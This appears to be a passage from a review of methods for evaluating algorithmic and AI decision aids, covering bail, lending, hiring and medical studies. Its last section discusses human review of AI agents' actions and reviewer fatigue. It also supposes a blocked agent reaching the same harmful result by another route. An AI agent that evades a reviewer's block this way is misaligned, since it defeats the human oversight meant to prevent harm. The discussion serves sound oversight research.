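[P(D=1, Y\*=1 | Z=1) − P(D=1, Y\*=1 | Z=0)] − w × [P(D=1, Y\*=0 | Z=1) − P(D=1, Y\*=0 | Z=0)]

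Every term concerns approved cases, so the records supply them all. D’Amour points out that the same quantity can be written with two rates that many organisations already track:

(1 + w) × (change in failure rate) − w × (change in approval rate)

In the example, this is (1 + w) × 1% − w × 3%. An organisation that already compares these rates in its experiments needs no new data, but it has to choose a value for w.

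### Why the AI alone gets only a range

Neither half of the trial shows what would happen if the AI decided by itself. When the researcher compares the AI with an unaided officer, the only uncertainty is again about the cases the officer declined but the AI would approve, which make up a share P(D=0, A=1) of all cases.

If all of these cases would go badly, the AI's errors cost P(D=0, A=1) more than the officer's. If all would go well, they cost w × P(D=0, A=1) less. The distance between the two extremes is:

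(1 + w) × P(D=0, A=1)

In the Dane County bail hearings described in the first section, the judge chose cash bail and the risk score favoured release in 9.4% of the unaided cases. With equal costs, the width is 2 × 0.094 = 0.188, or almost 19 percentage points.

The other half of the trial can narrow this range, because it shows how a second decision-maker fared with comparable cases. Suppose the AI would approve 800 of every 1,000 applications. The unaided officers approved 750 of these, with 92 defaults. The outcomes of the other 50 are unknown, so the AI's total could be anywhere from 92 to 142. The officers who saw the recommendations approved 770 of the AI's choices, with 115 defaults, which gives a range from 115 to 145. The true figure must lie in both ranges, so it is between 115 and 142. The unaided officers also approved 800 applications in total, but had only 112 defaults. Ignoring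 sampling error, the AI alone would therefore do worse than they did. Their half of the trial could not have shown this by itself, because 112 falls within its range of 92 to 142.

With both halves, the width becomes:

(1 + w) × [P(A=1) − max P(A=1, D=1, Y\*=1) − max P(A=1, D=1, Y\*=0)]

where each "max" is the higher of the values from the two halves. In the example, at least 115 of the AI's 800 choices would default and at least 658 would repay, which leaves 27 unresolved. D’Amour explains why the range can't shrink further without extra assumptions. Nobody sees how the same case would have been decided both with and without the recommendation, so the researcher can't tell how far the approvals in one half overlap with those in the other. His comparison with contraction is also useful. Lakkaraju and colleagues' approach relies on the single decision-maker who approves the most cases, whereas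 this one can take the defaults from one half and the repaid loans from the other.

Researchers can calculate the range separately for groups of cases with similar files and average the results, which sometimes narrows the range further. They can also calculate a range for any algorithm that runs on the files, including one built after the trial.

### The Wisconsin trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied these methods to their own trial in Dane County. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, a points formula based on a defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history. On the scale for new crimes, for example, a pending charge adds three points and being 22 or younger adds two. A fixed rule turns the points into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge could also read a police affidavit about the arrest and hear from the defence about the defendant's family and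 job.

The randomised period ran from mid-2017 to 2019. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that only one judge took part, and that this judge saw the score for even-numbered cases. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the cases enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe it as an illustration rather than the trial's final result.

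| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Judge agreed with the score | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge more lenient than the score | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge stricter than the score | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the score made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often (standard error 2.0). The judge released almost exactly the same share of defendants either way, so the score mainly changed who was released. The researchers found no statistically significant change in the judge's error rate, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

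The trial could easily have missed a modest improvement. In April 2025, the team presented a slightly different version of the data. In that version, 211 of the 705 people whom the judge released without cash bail when deciding alone committed a new crime, compared with 202 of 705 when the judge had the score. If both kinds of error count equally, the formula above gives a fall in the error rate of 1.7 percentage points, but a simple 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of more than 5. The published estimates also adjust for recorded facts, which should make them somewhat more precise. Without such adjustment, a trial would need about 25,000 cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement.

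Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the trial data to look for the best rule for when to show the judge the score, with new crimes as the outcome. Under the rule they found, the judge sees the score only when a defendant has high scores for both missed court dates and new crimes, plus a warning for violence. This lowered the estimated error rate by only one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

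### The score and a language model on their own

Following the score automatically would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. The score showed no clear advantage in avoiding the opposite error, releasing people who then reoffend.

The result depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is considered relative to a release that goes wrong. For new crimes, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Below these thresholds the comparison is inconclusive, including when the two errors are weighted equally. The data did not favour the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

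For new violent crimes, the judge does better at relative costs as low as 0.35. This is partly because such crimes were rare. About 5% of the defendants had one on record, so this measure counts almost every additional cash bail as an error, which makes the stricter decision-maker look worse.

The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open-weight language model that Meta released in April 2024. They gave it the 12 facts behind the score and asked it to act as a Dane County judge, answering 0 or 1 and then explaining its choice. Llama 3 also imposed far more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, in every subgroup and for all three outcomes.

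This result is not evidence about the models of late 2026. Llama 3 was more than two years old by then, and the researchers tried only one prompt, which asked for the answer before any reasoning. They gave the model no examples of past cases and no guidance on how many people to release, so its strictness may have come from an arbitrary cut-off rather than an inability to rank defendants. Anyone with the case files can repeat the test on a newer model without running a new trial.

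### Why New York looked different

Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm in New York could match the stricter judges' jailing rate with fewer missed court dates. The Wisconsin result seems to contradict this, but the studies differ in several ways.

The algorithms had little in common. New York's algorithm was a machine-learning model that the researchers trained on a very large number of local cases, while Wisconsin's score adds up points for ten facts. A model that can use combinations of facts should rank defendants better, and a score that ranks them poorly would have done badly under either method.

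Another difference is that the New York comparison counted missed court dates, while the main Wisconsin analysis counts new crimes. This probably explains little, because the Wisconsin score also led to more unnecessary cash bail when the researchers counted missed court dates instead.

How each study handles strictness matters more. The New York researchers held the jailing rate fixed, so their algorithm couldn't do worse merely by being stricter than the judges. In Wisconsin, the score recommended cash bail in 36.5% of the unaided cases and the judge imposed it in 25.2%. Part of the score's poor performance therefore comes from being stricter than the judge, rather than from less skill. A researcher could separate the two by raising the score's cut-off until it recommended cash bail as often as the judge imposed it, then recalculating the range.

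Finally, in the New York comparison based on recorded outcomes, the algorithm benefited from the lenient judges' screening. The Wisconsin analysis evaluates the score alone, without assuming anything about the people the score would release but the judge would not. It also compares the score with only one judge, who may have been better than most.

### When judges adapt to the trial

The analysis also assumes that the judge's decision in one case doesn't depend on whether other cases came with a score. Raji and Liu doubt this, because people like to decide consistently. A judge who sees a score in only half of all cases might ignore it, or might learn from it and apply what they learned to the other half.

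In their model, a judge who sees more contrary advice follows a larger share of it. Suppose the probability that a loan officer follows the AI's advice to change a decision is 20% + 40% × (share of cases with a recommendation), and that following every recommendation would add 100 approvals per 1,000 applications. In a trial that shows recommendations in half of each officer's cases, officers follow 40% of the contrary advice, and the trial finds 40 additional approvals per 1,000 applications with a recommendation. If the lender then shows recommendations in every case, officers follow 60% of the contrary advice, and the lender gets 60 additional approvals per 1,000.

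The result depends on how the treated cases are spread across officers. If one officer sees recommendations for every application and another sees none, the trial measures the full 60. But two officers may also differ in skill or leniency, so this version needs many officers.

A trial that covers half of officers' cases could also overstate the effect, because officers with limited time may respond less as warnings of high risk pile up, and officers who see the AI make mistakes may stop trusting it. Raji and Liu simulated such behaviour with the Wisconsin data and invented judges. Changing how the treated cases were spread altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, who made up 8% of the sample, but hardly at all for white men. Because the judges were invented, these results show how large the problem could be but don't show how the real judge behaved.

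The Wisconsin team tested for spillovers between cases and found no significant sign of them. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected this type. It checks whether the order of cases with and without a score matters, but a judge who has settled into a habit after many hearings will respond the same way whatever the order. The habit depends on the overall share of cases with a score, which the test does not change.

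Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They divide the effect of assistance in each case into an immediate effect, from seeing a recommendation for the first time, and a habituation effect, from getting used to the assistance. Assistance might help at first and then do harm as users stop checking it. They also define a "skilling effect", the change in how well people decide when the assistance is taken away. If relying on the AI weakens officers' own judgment, their unaided decisions during the trial will be worse than before it, and the AI will look more helpful than it is.

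In one of their models, people gradually follow the algorithm more often. Over a long trial that randomises individual cases, the estimated gain in correct decisions falls short of the gain from constant use by:

(1 − p) × (2m − 1) × b

p is the share of cases with a recommendation, m is the share of recommendations that are correct, and b is how much more often fully accustomed users follow recommendations than new users do. If p is 50%, m is 80% and b is 20 percentage points, the trial understates the improvement by six percentage points.

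Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising decision-makers instead of cases. Some would always see the recommendations, some never would, and others would start or stop at randomly chosen times. This design can estimate each effect separately, but much less precisely. It also needs several decision-makers, so a court with one bail judge can't use it. In one set of simulations, it estimated the overall effect more accurately than randomising cases only with more than about 175 decision-makers if their habits changed strongly, and more than about 3,700 if they changed slightly.

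Spillovers are also a concern, because a recommendation for one patient may affect the treatment of another. Doctors may tell each other that an alert is useless, or compete for the same intensive-care beds. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites in such settings.

Blinding the defendant doesn't prevent every side effect either. Dane County's judge could also order monitoring or drug tests, or tell defendants to stay away from certain people, and Ben-Michael and colleagues leave these orders out of their analysis. If the score led the judge to attach more conditions to release, it could have changed defendants' behaviour without changing the recorded decision.

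### Assigning cases to a machine

A trial can remove the AI's missing outcomes by letting it decide a random share of cases. The difference in error costs between the AI and the humans is then exact, for the same reason as when comparing officers with and without recommendations.

Not every trial that assigns people to an AI does this. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that randomly assigned job applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire in all three groups. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). The company received 70,884 applications and randomised 67,056 of them, and the main comparison covers the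 53,660 that went directly to an AI or a human interviewer (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review).

Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive a job offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. These figures count all applicants, including those the recruiters rejected, so missing outcomes are not a problem. Because starts and retention rose by nearly the same percentage, the additional recruits seem to have stayed about as often as the others. The recruiters therefore found more acceptable workers when an AI did the interviews. However, 30 days is a short time. Applicants also knew whether an AI had interviewed them, which might have affected whether they took the job or stayed. The trial tested an AI that collects information for human decision-makers rather than one that replaces their judgment.

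*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large US car lender that introduced an automated system in 2013. The lender assigned each of about 2 million loan applications, with equal probability, to be decided by human underwriters or by the system. The applications led to about 140,000 loans. The system's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the humans', and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8%.

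These results compare the loans each side made, not all the applications it received. The machine's lower default rate is therefore a conditional failure rate, and may be lower because the machine was stricter rather than better at judging applicants. The machine also charged interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, so some of the additional profit came from pricing rather than from choosing safer borrowers. Randomisation allows a fairer comparison, because the lender can count defaults and repaid loans per application in each half.

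In the version published in 2025, Jansen and colleagues report that humans did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wide just below a loan-to-value ratio of 125%, above which the lender required special approval and a higher interest rate. Human underwriters who wanted to win business had a reason to favour risky borrowers just under this limit, and after three years the machine's loans there had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the humans' loans. Some of the machine's apparent advantage in prediction may therefore come from having no incentive to close a deal, and the lender might have achieved part of the same gain by changing how it rewarded its staff.

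## Do human overseers improve on the algorithm they can override?

The car lender's machine decided its half of the applications alone. In court, a judge usually makes the final decision even when an algorithm makes a recommendation, in the hope that the judge will correct the algorithm's mistakes. But the judge can also introduce mistakes by overriding correct recommendations.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override it, using 37,855 bail cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where 62 judges worked in rotating shifts. They found that 90% of the judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, and 10% do better. This main result is the same in their 2023 working paper and in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

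For each defendant, the judge receives a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. Each score is based on points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. The report also contains facts that are not used in the scores, including details of the charge, whether the defendant is homeless, and any warnings from the pretrial officer. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which is held by video and generally lasts less than five minutes.

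The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Of these, 54% went free anyway, while 12% of the defendants it would have released stayed in jail, so the judges overrode it in 18% of all cases. The researchers count defendants who never paid the required bail as detained.

### Matching the judge's approval rate

A person can override an algorithm without disagreeing about anybody's risk. Suppose a lender's AI recommends approving 900 of every 1,000 applications, and a cautious officer approves only the 800 that the AI rates as safest. The officer has overridden 100 recommendations, but only because of a stricter cut-off. To remove such differences in leniency, Angelova and colleagues move the algorithm's cut-off until it would approve the same share of cases as the judge. Their measure for judge j is:

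Δⱼ = P(Y\*=1 | D(j)=1) − P(Y\*=1 | score ≤ sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the matching cut-off, and both terms are conditional failure rates. The cautious officer has a Δ of zero. Suppose another officer also approves 800 applicants, but not the same 800, and 14% of them default, compared with 12% of the AI's. That officer has a Δ of two percentage points. Because the officer and the AI approve the same number, the 16 additional defaults must come from the officer choosing some applicants over others whom the AI preferred.

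The first term comes from court records. The second includes people whom the algorithm would release but the judge jailed, so the researchers have to estimate it. At each cut-off, they extrapolate from failure rates across judges to the rate expected if everyone were released.

### Worse than the algorithm, and perhaps worse than a lottery

The defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher (standard error 0.5) than the algorithm's choices would have had at the same release rates. The researchers estimate that automating the decisions would prevent about 300 offences a year. They also compared each judge with a lottery that releases the same share of defendants at random. The table shows the share of judges who did worse than each alternative, with standard errors in brackets.

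| Analysis | Worse than the algorithm | Worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% (6) | 69% (14) |
| Local-linear extrapolation | 98% (6) | 92% (16) |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% (7) | 41% (16) |
| Missed court dates only | 76% (7) | 20% (13) |
| New arrests only | 89% (6) | 84% (12) |
| New violent arrests only | 94% (6) | 92% (13) |

Most judges do worse than the algorithm in every row, but the comparison with a lottery is much less stable. A judge does worse than a lottery only if the people jailed are safer than the people released. In this city, 15.9% of released defendants got into trouble, and the estimated average for all defendants was 14.7%. These figures imply a rate of only about 9% for the jailed defendants, though sampling error alone would allow any rate from zero to about 20%. Similar calculations for New York implied that judges there had jailed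 much riskier people than they released.

A simpler estimate, however, suggests that judges as a group do slightly better than a lottery, but still one or two percentage points worse than the algorithm. Among released defendants, 29% of those the algorithm recommended detaining got into trouble, compared with 14% of the rest. If jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recommendation, the average for all defendants would be between 16% and 17%, which is the rate expected from releasing defendants by lottery.

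Without quasi-random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The upper figure assumes that every jailed defendant would have neither offended nor missed court if released, and the lower figure assumes that every one would have done one or the other. Because the judges' caseloads were comparable, the researchers could extrapolate to the most lenient judge at each cut-off before applying bounds, which narrowed the range to between 87% and 90%.

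### How certain is the best tenth?

The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants, so the misconduct rate among one judge's released defendants has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If all 62 judges were exactly as good as the algorithm, the six with the best records would still appear to beat it by almost three points on average, purely by chance.

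To correct for this, the researchers assume that the judges' true values of Δ follow a bell curve. They estimate its width after removing the sampling noise, then average the probabilities that each judge's Δ is above zero. With a more flexible curve, the estimated share of judges who do worse than the algorithm is 92% instead of 90%. But the 10% who do better are only about six of the 62 judges, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from zero to about 22%. The evidence that most judges do worse than the algorithm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any do better.

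Differences between judges seem to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For each point worse that a judge was predicted to do based on the earlier half, the judge did 0.69 points worse in the later half (standard error 0.27).

### Is the comparison fair to the judges?

A points score is a weak algorithm by current standards, and the judges compared even less well with a stronger one. When the researchers trained gradient-boosted decision trees on the same facts, misconduct fell by a further 0.4 percentage points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

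The judges also saw the score before they decided, and it influenced them. Release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. The study therefore compares judges who have the algorithm's help with the algorithm alone. It can't show how well the same judges would decide without a score, or whether showing them one was a good idea, which the Wisconsin trial examined.

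The researchers assume that judges pursue the objective set by law, which allows bail judges in this city to consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. A judge who cared most about serious crimes could still look unskilled when all misconduct counts equally. But when the researchers weighted each type of offence by its estimated cost to society, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was still 91%. Judges also did not generally give up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. Among white and non-white defendants with the same misconduct potential, about two thirds of judges had a larger gap in release rates than the algorithm did, and the more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps. Some judges may still have had unrecorded aims that the law forbids, such as sparing a parent from jail.

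### What the better judges did differently

The researchers labelled judges "low-skill" if they had at least a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and called the others "high-skill". The high-skill group handled 21% of the cases, so it is broader than the estimated best tenth. Its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher. Part of each gap may be luck, because the researchers sorted the judges by their results in these same cases.

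High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used, and the two models performed almost identically. High-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The main difference therefore seems to be how the judges used information that the algorithm didn't have.

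Some of that information was in the report. An out-of-state address is a weak predictor of risk, but defendants who had one were about 9 percentage points less likely than similar defendants to be free before trial if they had a low-skill judge, and 3 points less likely if they had a high-skill judge. Low-skill judges also gave less weight than high-skill judges to a charge of violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct.

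After a judge heard the case of somebody arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent felony while on pretrial release, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The rate fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and barely changed among high-skill judges, but the difference between the groups is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064).

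In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug problems and financial resources when deciding whether to require money for release. Judges with a career in the police were less likely to be in the high-skill group, and no other background characteristic was linked to performance. With so few judges, these differences are only suggestive.

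High-skill judges also attached different conditions to release. They required money bail 9.9 percentage points less often, and ordered drug or alcohol treatment 9.3 points more often and supervision 12.8 points more often. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as better use of private information. But treatment and supervision may prevent misconduct, which would violate the exclusion restriction. Some of these judges may have beaten the algorithm by helping the people they released rather than by choosing safer people to release.

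### Overrides in other workplaces

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned whether each applicant was in the highest, middle or lowest group but could still hire whom they liked, according to a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*. Testing increased new workers' average time in the job by about 15%. Managers who more often chose lower-scoring applicants over higher-scoring ones hired people who left sooner, even when the applicant pools were similar.

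In hiring, then, frequent overrides were a warning sign, but among the bail judges the override rate had no statistically significant link with skill. A court that limited the number of overrides might therefore restrain good and bad judges alike.

Other experts have used their discretion well. In a 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues describe a study by Maria De-Arteaga and co-authors in which staff at a child-abuse hotline were more likely to override a risk score when the system had miscalculated it. But in a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors gave professional radiologists an algorithm's predictions, and Angelova and colleagues report that these made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also received contextual information.

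Overrides are also an imperfect measure of what an expert believes. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) examined a Kentucky law that from June 2011 recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk. Judges could already see these risk levels, and Albright estimates they had been using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright finds that the recommendation itself raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the threshold. Judges could override it by saying a couple of words to a court officer, such as "flight risk".

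Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because a judge can point to the official advice if a released defendant commits a crime. The bail judges' reaction to violent crimes may have a similar cause. A judge who fears public anger might jail more people without believing that defendants have become more dangerous.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates hardly changed. Judges may therefore override the algorithm less often because they are more worried about blame, rather than because they agree with it more often.

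### Testing for knowledge beyond the algorithm

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still know something useful that it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues propose a test for such knowledge in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). If an expert adds nothing to the recorded facts, their decisions should be unrelated to the outcomes among cases with the same facts. This is the "missing at random" condition again, but researchers can test it instead of assuming it when they have outcomes for both kinds of decision. They pair cases with identical facts, randomly swap the expert's decisions within each pair, and check whether the swapped decisions fit the outcomes as well as the real ones.

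Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The doctors admitted 86% of them to hospital, and 55% of their decisions were correct in hindsight. A simple alternative was to score each patient on nine facts and admit anyone who scored above 1. This rule was correct for 60% of patients and caught 98% of the serious cases, while the doctors caught 99%.

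Yet the doctors clearly used information that wasn't in the score. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, swapping the doctors' decisions would have made them less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in only two. In the other pairs, a swap would not have changed accuracy because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. A doctor might have learned, for instance, that a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score doesn't include.

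The test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. But being in hospital might make an urgent procedure more likely, and the researchers counted such procedures as evidence that admission was right. This is less of a concern because a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, and the researchers also counted patients who went home but returned within 30 days.

Bail records can't support this test because outcomes are known only for defendants who were released. Comparing judges with a model of their own decisions is a partial substitute, but it depends on extrapolating outcomes for defendants who were jailed.

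### Who should be allowed to override?

A court could let only its best judges override the algorithm, but the bail study suggests the added benefit would be small. Following the algorithm in every case would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 points. Letting the high-skill judges keep their discretion would lower it by only about 0.3 points more, because they were 1.5 points better than the algorithm and handled only 21% of the cases. Even this estimate is probably too high, since some of those judges were merely lucky.

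The court would also struggle to identify the judges who do better than the algorithm. It would need roughly 5,000 of a judge's cases to have an 80% chance of confirming that the judge is 1.5 points better. That is about eight times as many cases as the average judge handled in nearly three and a half years. The court could instead choose a group of judges based on their earlier cases and check the group's results on later ones, which needs less data than testing each judge separately.

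Another option is to limit overrides by type of case instead of by person. Rambachan's results for New York supported automating only the decisions about the safest and riskiest defendants. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, offer a more general way to decide where human judgment is useful. They look for groups of cases within which no algorithm of a chosen type can predict who is at higher risk, then check whether experts can. With simple decision trees as the chosen type, they reduced more than 5,000 combinations of the bleeding patients' characteristics to seven groups. A hospital could then ask for a doctor's opinion only in the groups where doctors add information, and it would have far more cases for judging each group than for judging each doctor.

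Angelova and colleagues also suggest giving the algorithm the information that the best judges use. If a record of mental illness or drug problems helps these judges predict misconduct, a new version of the score could include it in every case, including those that go to weaker judges. Even the best judges would then have fewer of the algorithm's mistakes to correct.

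## Do these designs carry over to AI systems that replace experts or work under them?

Nearly all the algorithms in the studies so far were points scores or statistical models that researchers fitted to one court's or hospital's records. Newer systems include language models that can read a whole case file, and agents that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Nobody seems to have published a leniency study of such systems or of the people who review their actions. Much of this section is therefore inference from how the methods work elsewhere, and the numerical examples are invented.

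### Scoring an AI on past cases

The simplest test is to run the AI on cases that experts have already decided. D'Amour notes that a researcher can usually account for all of an AI's inputs, which is impossible with a human expert. Contraction, extrapolation and bounds require only the AI's decisions, not knowledge of how it was built, so they should work as well for a language model as for a points-based score.

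However, a language model's training data may include the outcomes. Court judgments, bankruptcy notices and news reports are often public, and a lender that buys a model usually can't check what its developer trained it on.

Suppose an AI can't judge borrowers at all but has access to the outcomes of a quarter of the lenient officer's 900 loans. In contraction, it has to decline 100 of the 900. It first declines the 36 borrowers in that quarter who defaulted, then picks 64 at random from the other 675, which removes about ten more defaults. That leaves about 98 of the original 144 defaults, compared with the middle officer's 112. The AI would seem to judge borrowers better than the middle officer, but on new applications it would do no better than choosing at random.

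The safest remedy is to use only cases whose outcomes became known after the model's training data ends. This works well for missed court dates, which take weeks or months to appear, but badly for five-year loans, because by the time enough of them have finished, the lender will probably want a newer model. Removing names and case numbers also helps, but an unusual set of facts can still identify a case.

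A lender also can't use old files to test approvals that no expert made, whatever kind of AI it uses. An AI that ranks cases very differently from the experts has the most room to improve on them, but it will also tend to make the most approvals that have no recorded outcome.

### Giving the AI a place in the rota

A lender can fill this gap by giving the AI a random share of live applications, as the car lender did. Suppose the AI is exactly as lenient as the strict officer.

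| Per 1,000 applications | Approved | Defaults | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officer | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| AI | 600 | 45 | 555 |

The AI made 15 more good loans and had 15 fewer defaults, so it did better however one weighs defaults against refusals of good loans. But a researcher who treated the AI as another loan officer and ran the kind of test Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe would report a violation of monotonicity, because two equally lenient decision-makers had different default rates.

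The AI must have refused at least 15 future defaulters whom the officer would have approved. Because both approved 600 applications, the AI must also have approved at least 15 people whom the officer would have refused. These people are evidence in the lender's trial that the AI is more skilled, but in a study that uses decision-makers as an instrument, some of them would be defiers and could distort the estimate.

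As with any failed test, the gap might have another cause. The lender randomized the applications itself, so only chance could have given the AI safer applicants. With 1,000 applications in each group, chance would produce a gap this large about 13% of the time. The lender would need roughly 3,500 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that size. Exclusion is harder to guarantee, because the AI's borrowers may also have paid lower interest rates.

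The lender should also leave the AI out when it estimates the officers' marginal failure rate. With equal caseloads, adding this AI to the three officers would raise the estimate from 27.7% to 30.3%, even though the officers' decisions had not changed. Adding a second officer identical to the strict one would barely change the estimate, to 27.6%. The AI's approval rate is below the group's average, so an applicant whom only the AI would approve gets a negative weight, which violates even average monotonicity.

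### Reviewing an AI's proposed actions

Many organisations have a person approve or block what an AI proposes. A blocked action, like a refused loan, has no outcome to observe, so an organisation can't tell from its logs whether its reviewers are preventing harm or only slowing down the work.

If cases are assigned to reviewers at random, differences between lenient and strict reviewers can help answer this. Suppose a company's AI agent proposes refunds, account changes and messages to customers, and software randomly sends each proposal to one of two groups of reviewers.

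| Per 10,000 proposed actions | Blocked | Allowed | Harmful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewers | 200 | 9,800 | 150 |
| Strict reviewers | 600 | 9,400 | 90 |

The strict reviewers blocked 400 more actions and let through 60 fewer harmful ones. Assuming they would also block every action that the lenient reviewers block, 60 of the 400 marginal actions were harmful, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 23%. A manager who applied the lenient reviewers' conditional failure rate of 1.5% to the 400 actions would conclude that the stricter review prevented only six harmful actions.

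The other 340 blocked actions were harmless. Strict review is therefore worthwhile if a harmful action does more than 340 / 60, or about 5.7, times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. Choosing between the two groups this way doesn't depend on monotonicity, because it compares their total results.

The company might also want to know how many harmful actions would go through without any review. Anywhere from none to all of the 200 actions that the lenient reviewers blocked might have been harmful, so the total could be anything from 150 to 350 per 10,000. To narrow this range, the company could let through a random sample of blocked actions whose effects it can reverse, such as small refunds.

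Simulations offer another way to learn what a blocked action would have done. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI supervisor watches an agent work in a simulated office. Before each action that can't be undone, the supervisor either allows it or replaces it with another. The supervisor loses credit both for disrupting an agent that would have succeeded and for letting one make a mistake. A researcher can replay a simulated task with and without the intervention and see both results, which is impossible with a real borrower. How well the results apply to real work depends on how closely the simulation resembles it.

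The agent in *ReplayRCA* carries on by itself after an intervention. Unlike a refused loan applicant, who can't default, a blocked agent may therefore reach the same harmful result by another route. Suppose agents did this for 25 of the 60 harmful actions that only the strict reviewers stopped. Those reviewers' tasks would end in 115 harmful results instead of 90, so the extra blocking would prevent only 35. The company should therefore assign a reviewer to a whole task and count all the harm that follows, including after a block. It should also cluster its standard errors by task.

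Reviewers may also become more lenient as they tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of two safeguards for the same coding agent, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. The second involves more oversight but leads to worse results, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes them more likely to approve actions reflexively. Raji and Liu note that most studies of judges treat their willingness to follow an algorithm as a fixed trait. A company that assumed the same about its reviewers could attribute their leniency to personality when the cause was a heavy workload.

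Tiredness probably reduces skill as well as strictness, so a busy reviewer may block some harmless actions that a fresh one would allow, which would violate monotonicity. The company can limit the problem by randomly assigning tasks among reviewers working at the same time with queues of similar length. It could also randomly vary queue lengths and measure how much more harm gets through when reviewers are busy.

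### Do people catch the AI's mistakes?

Review works best when people and the AI make different mistakes, which researchers call human-AI complementarity. *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, presents it as a goal for the oversight of advanced AI. It is less clear whether people and AI systems achieve it in practice.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same questions on general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*). The model alone answered 68.9% correctly, and the majority vote of the human participants was correct on 49.9%. Using the humans' and the model's confidence to choose between their answers raised accuracy to only 69.3%.

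People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers and the model's could have raised accuracy to almost 78%. The method used achieved less than a twentieth of that gain because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. People also rarely corrected the model after seeing its reasoning. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing participants its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from participants adopting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, they improved by 5.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

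On one of the deception tests, the majority vote scored 83.3% and the model scored 81.7%, a difference of one question out of 60. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Specialists might catch more errors in their own field, especially if they had information the model lacked, but stronger models may leave fewer errors that people can recognise.

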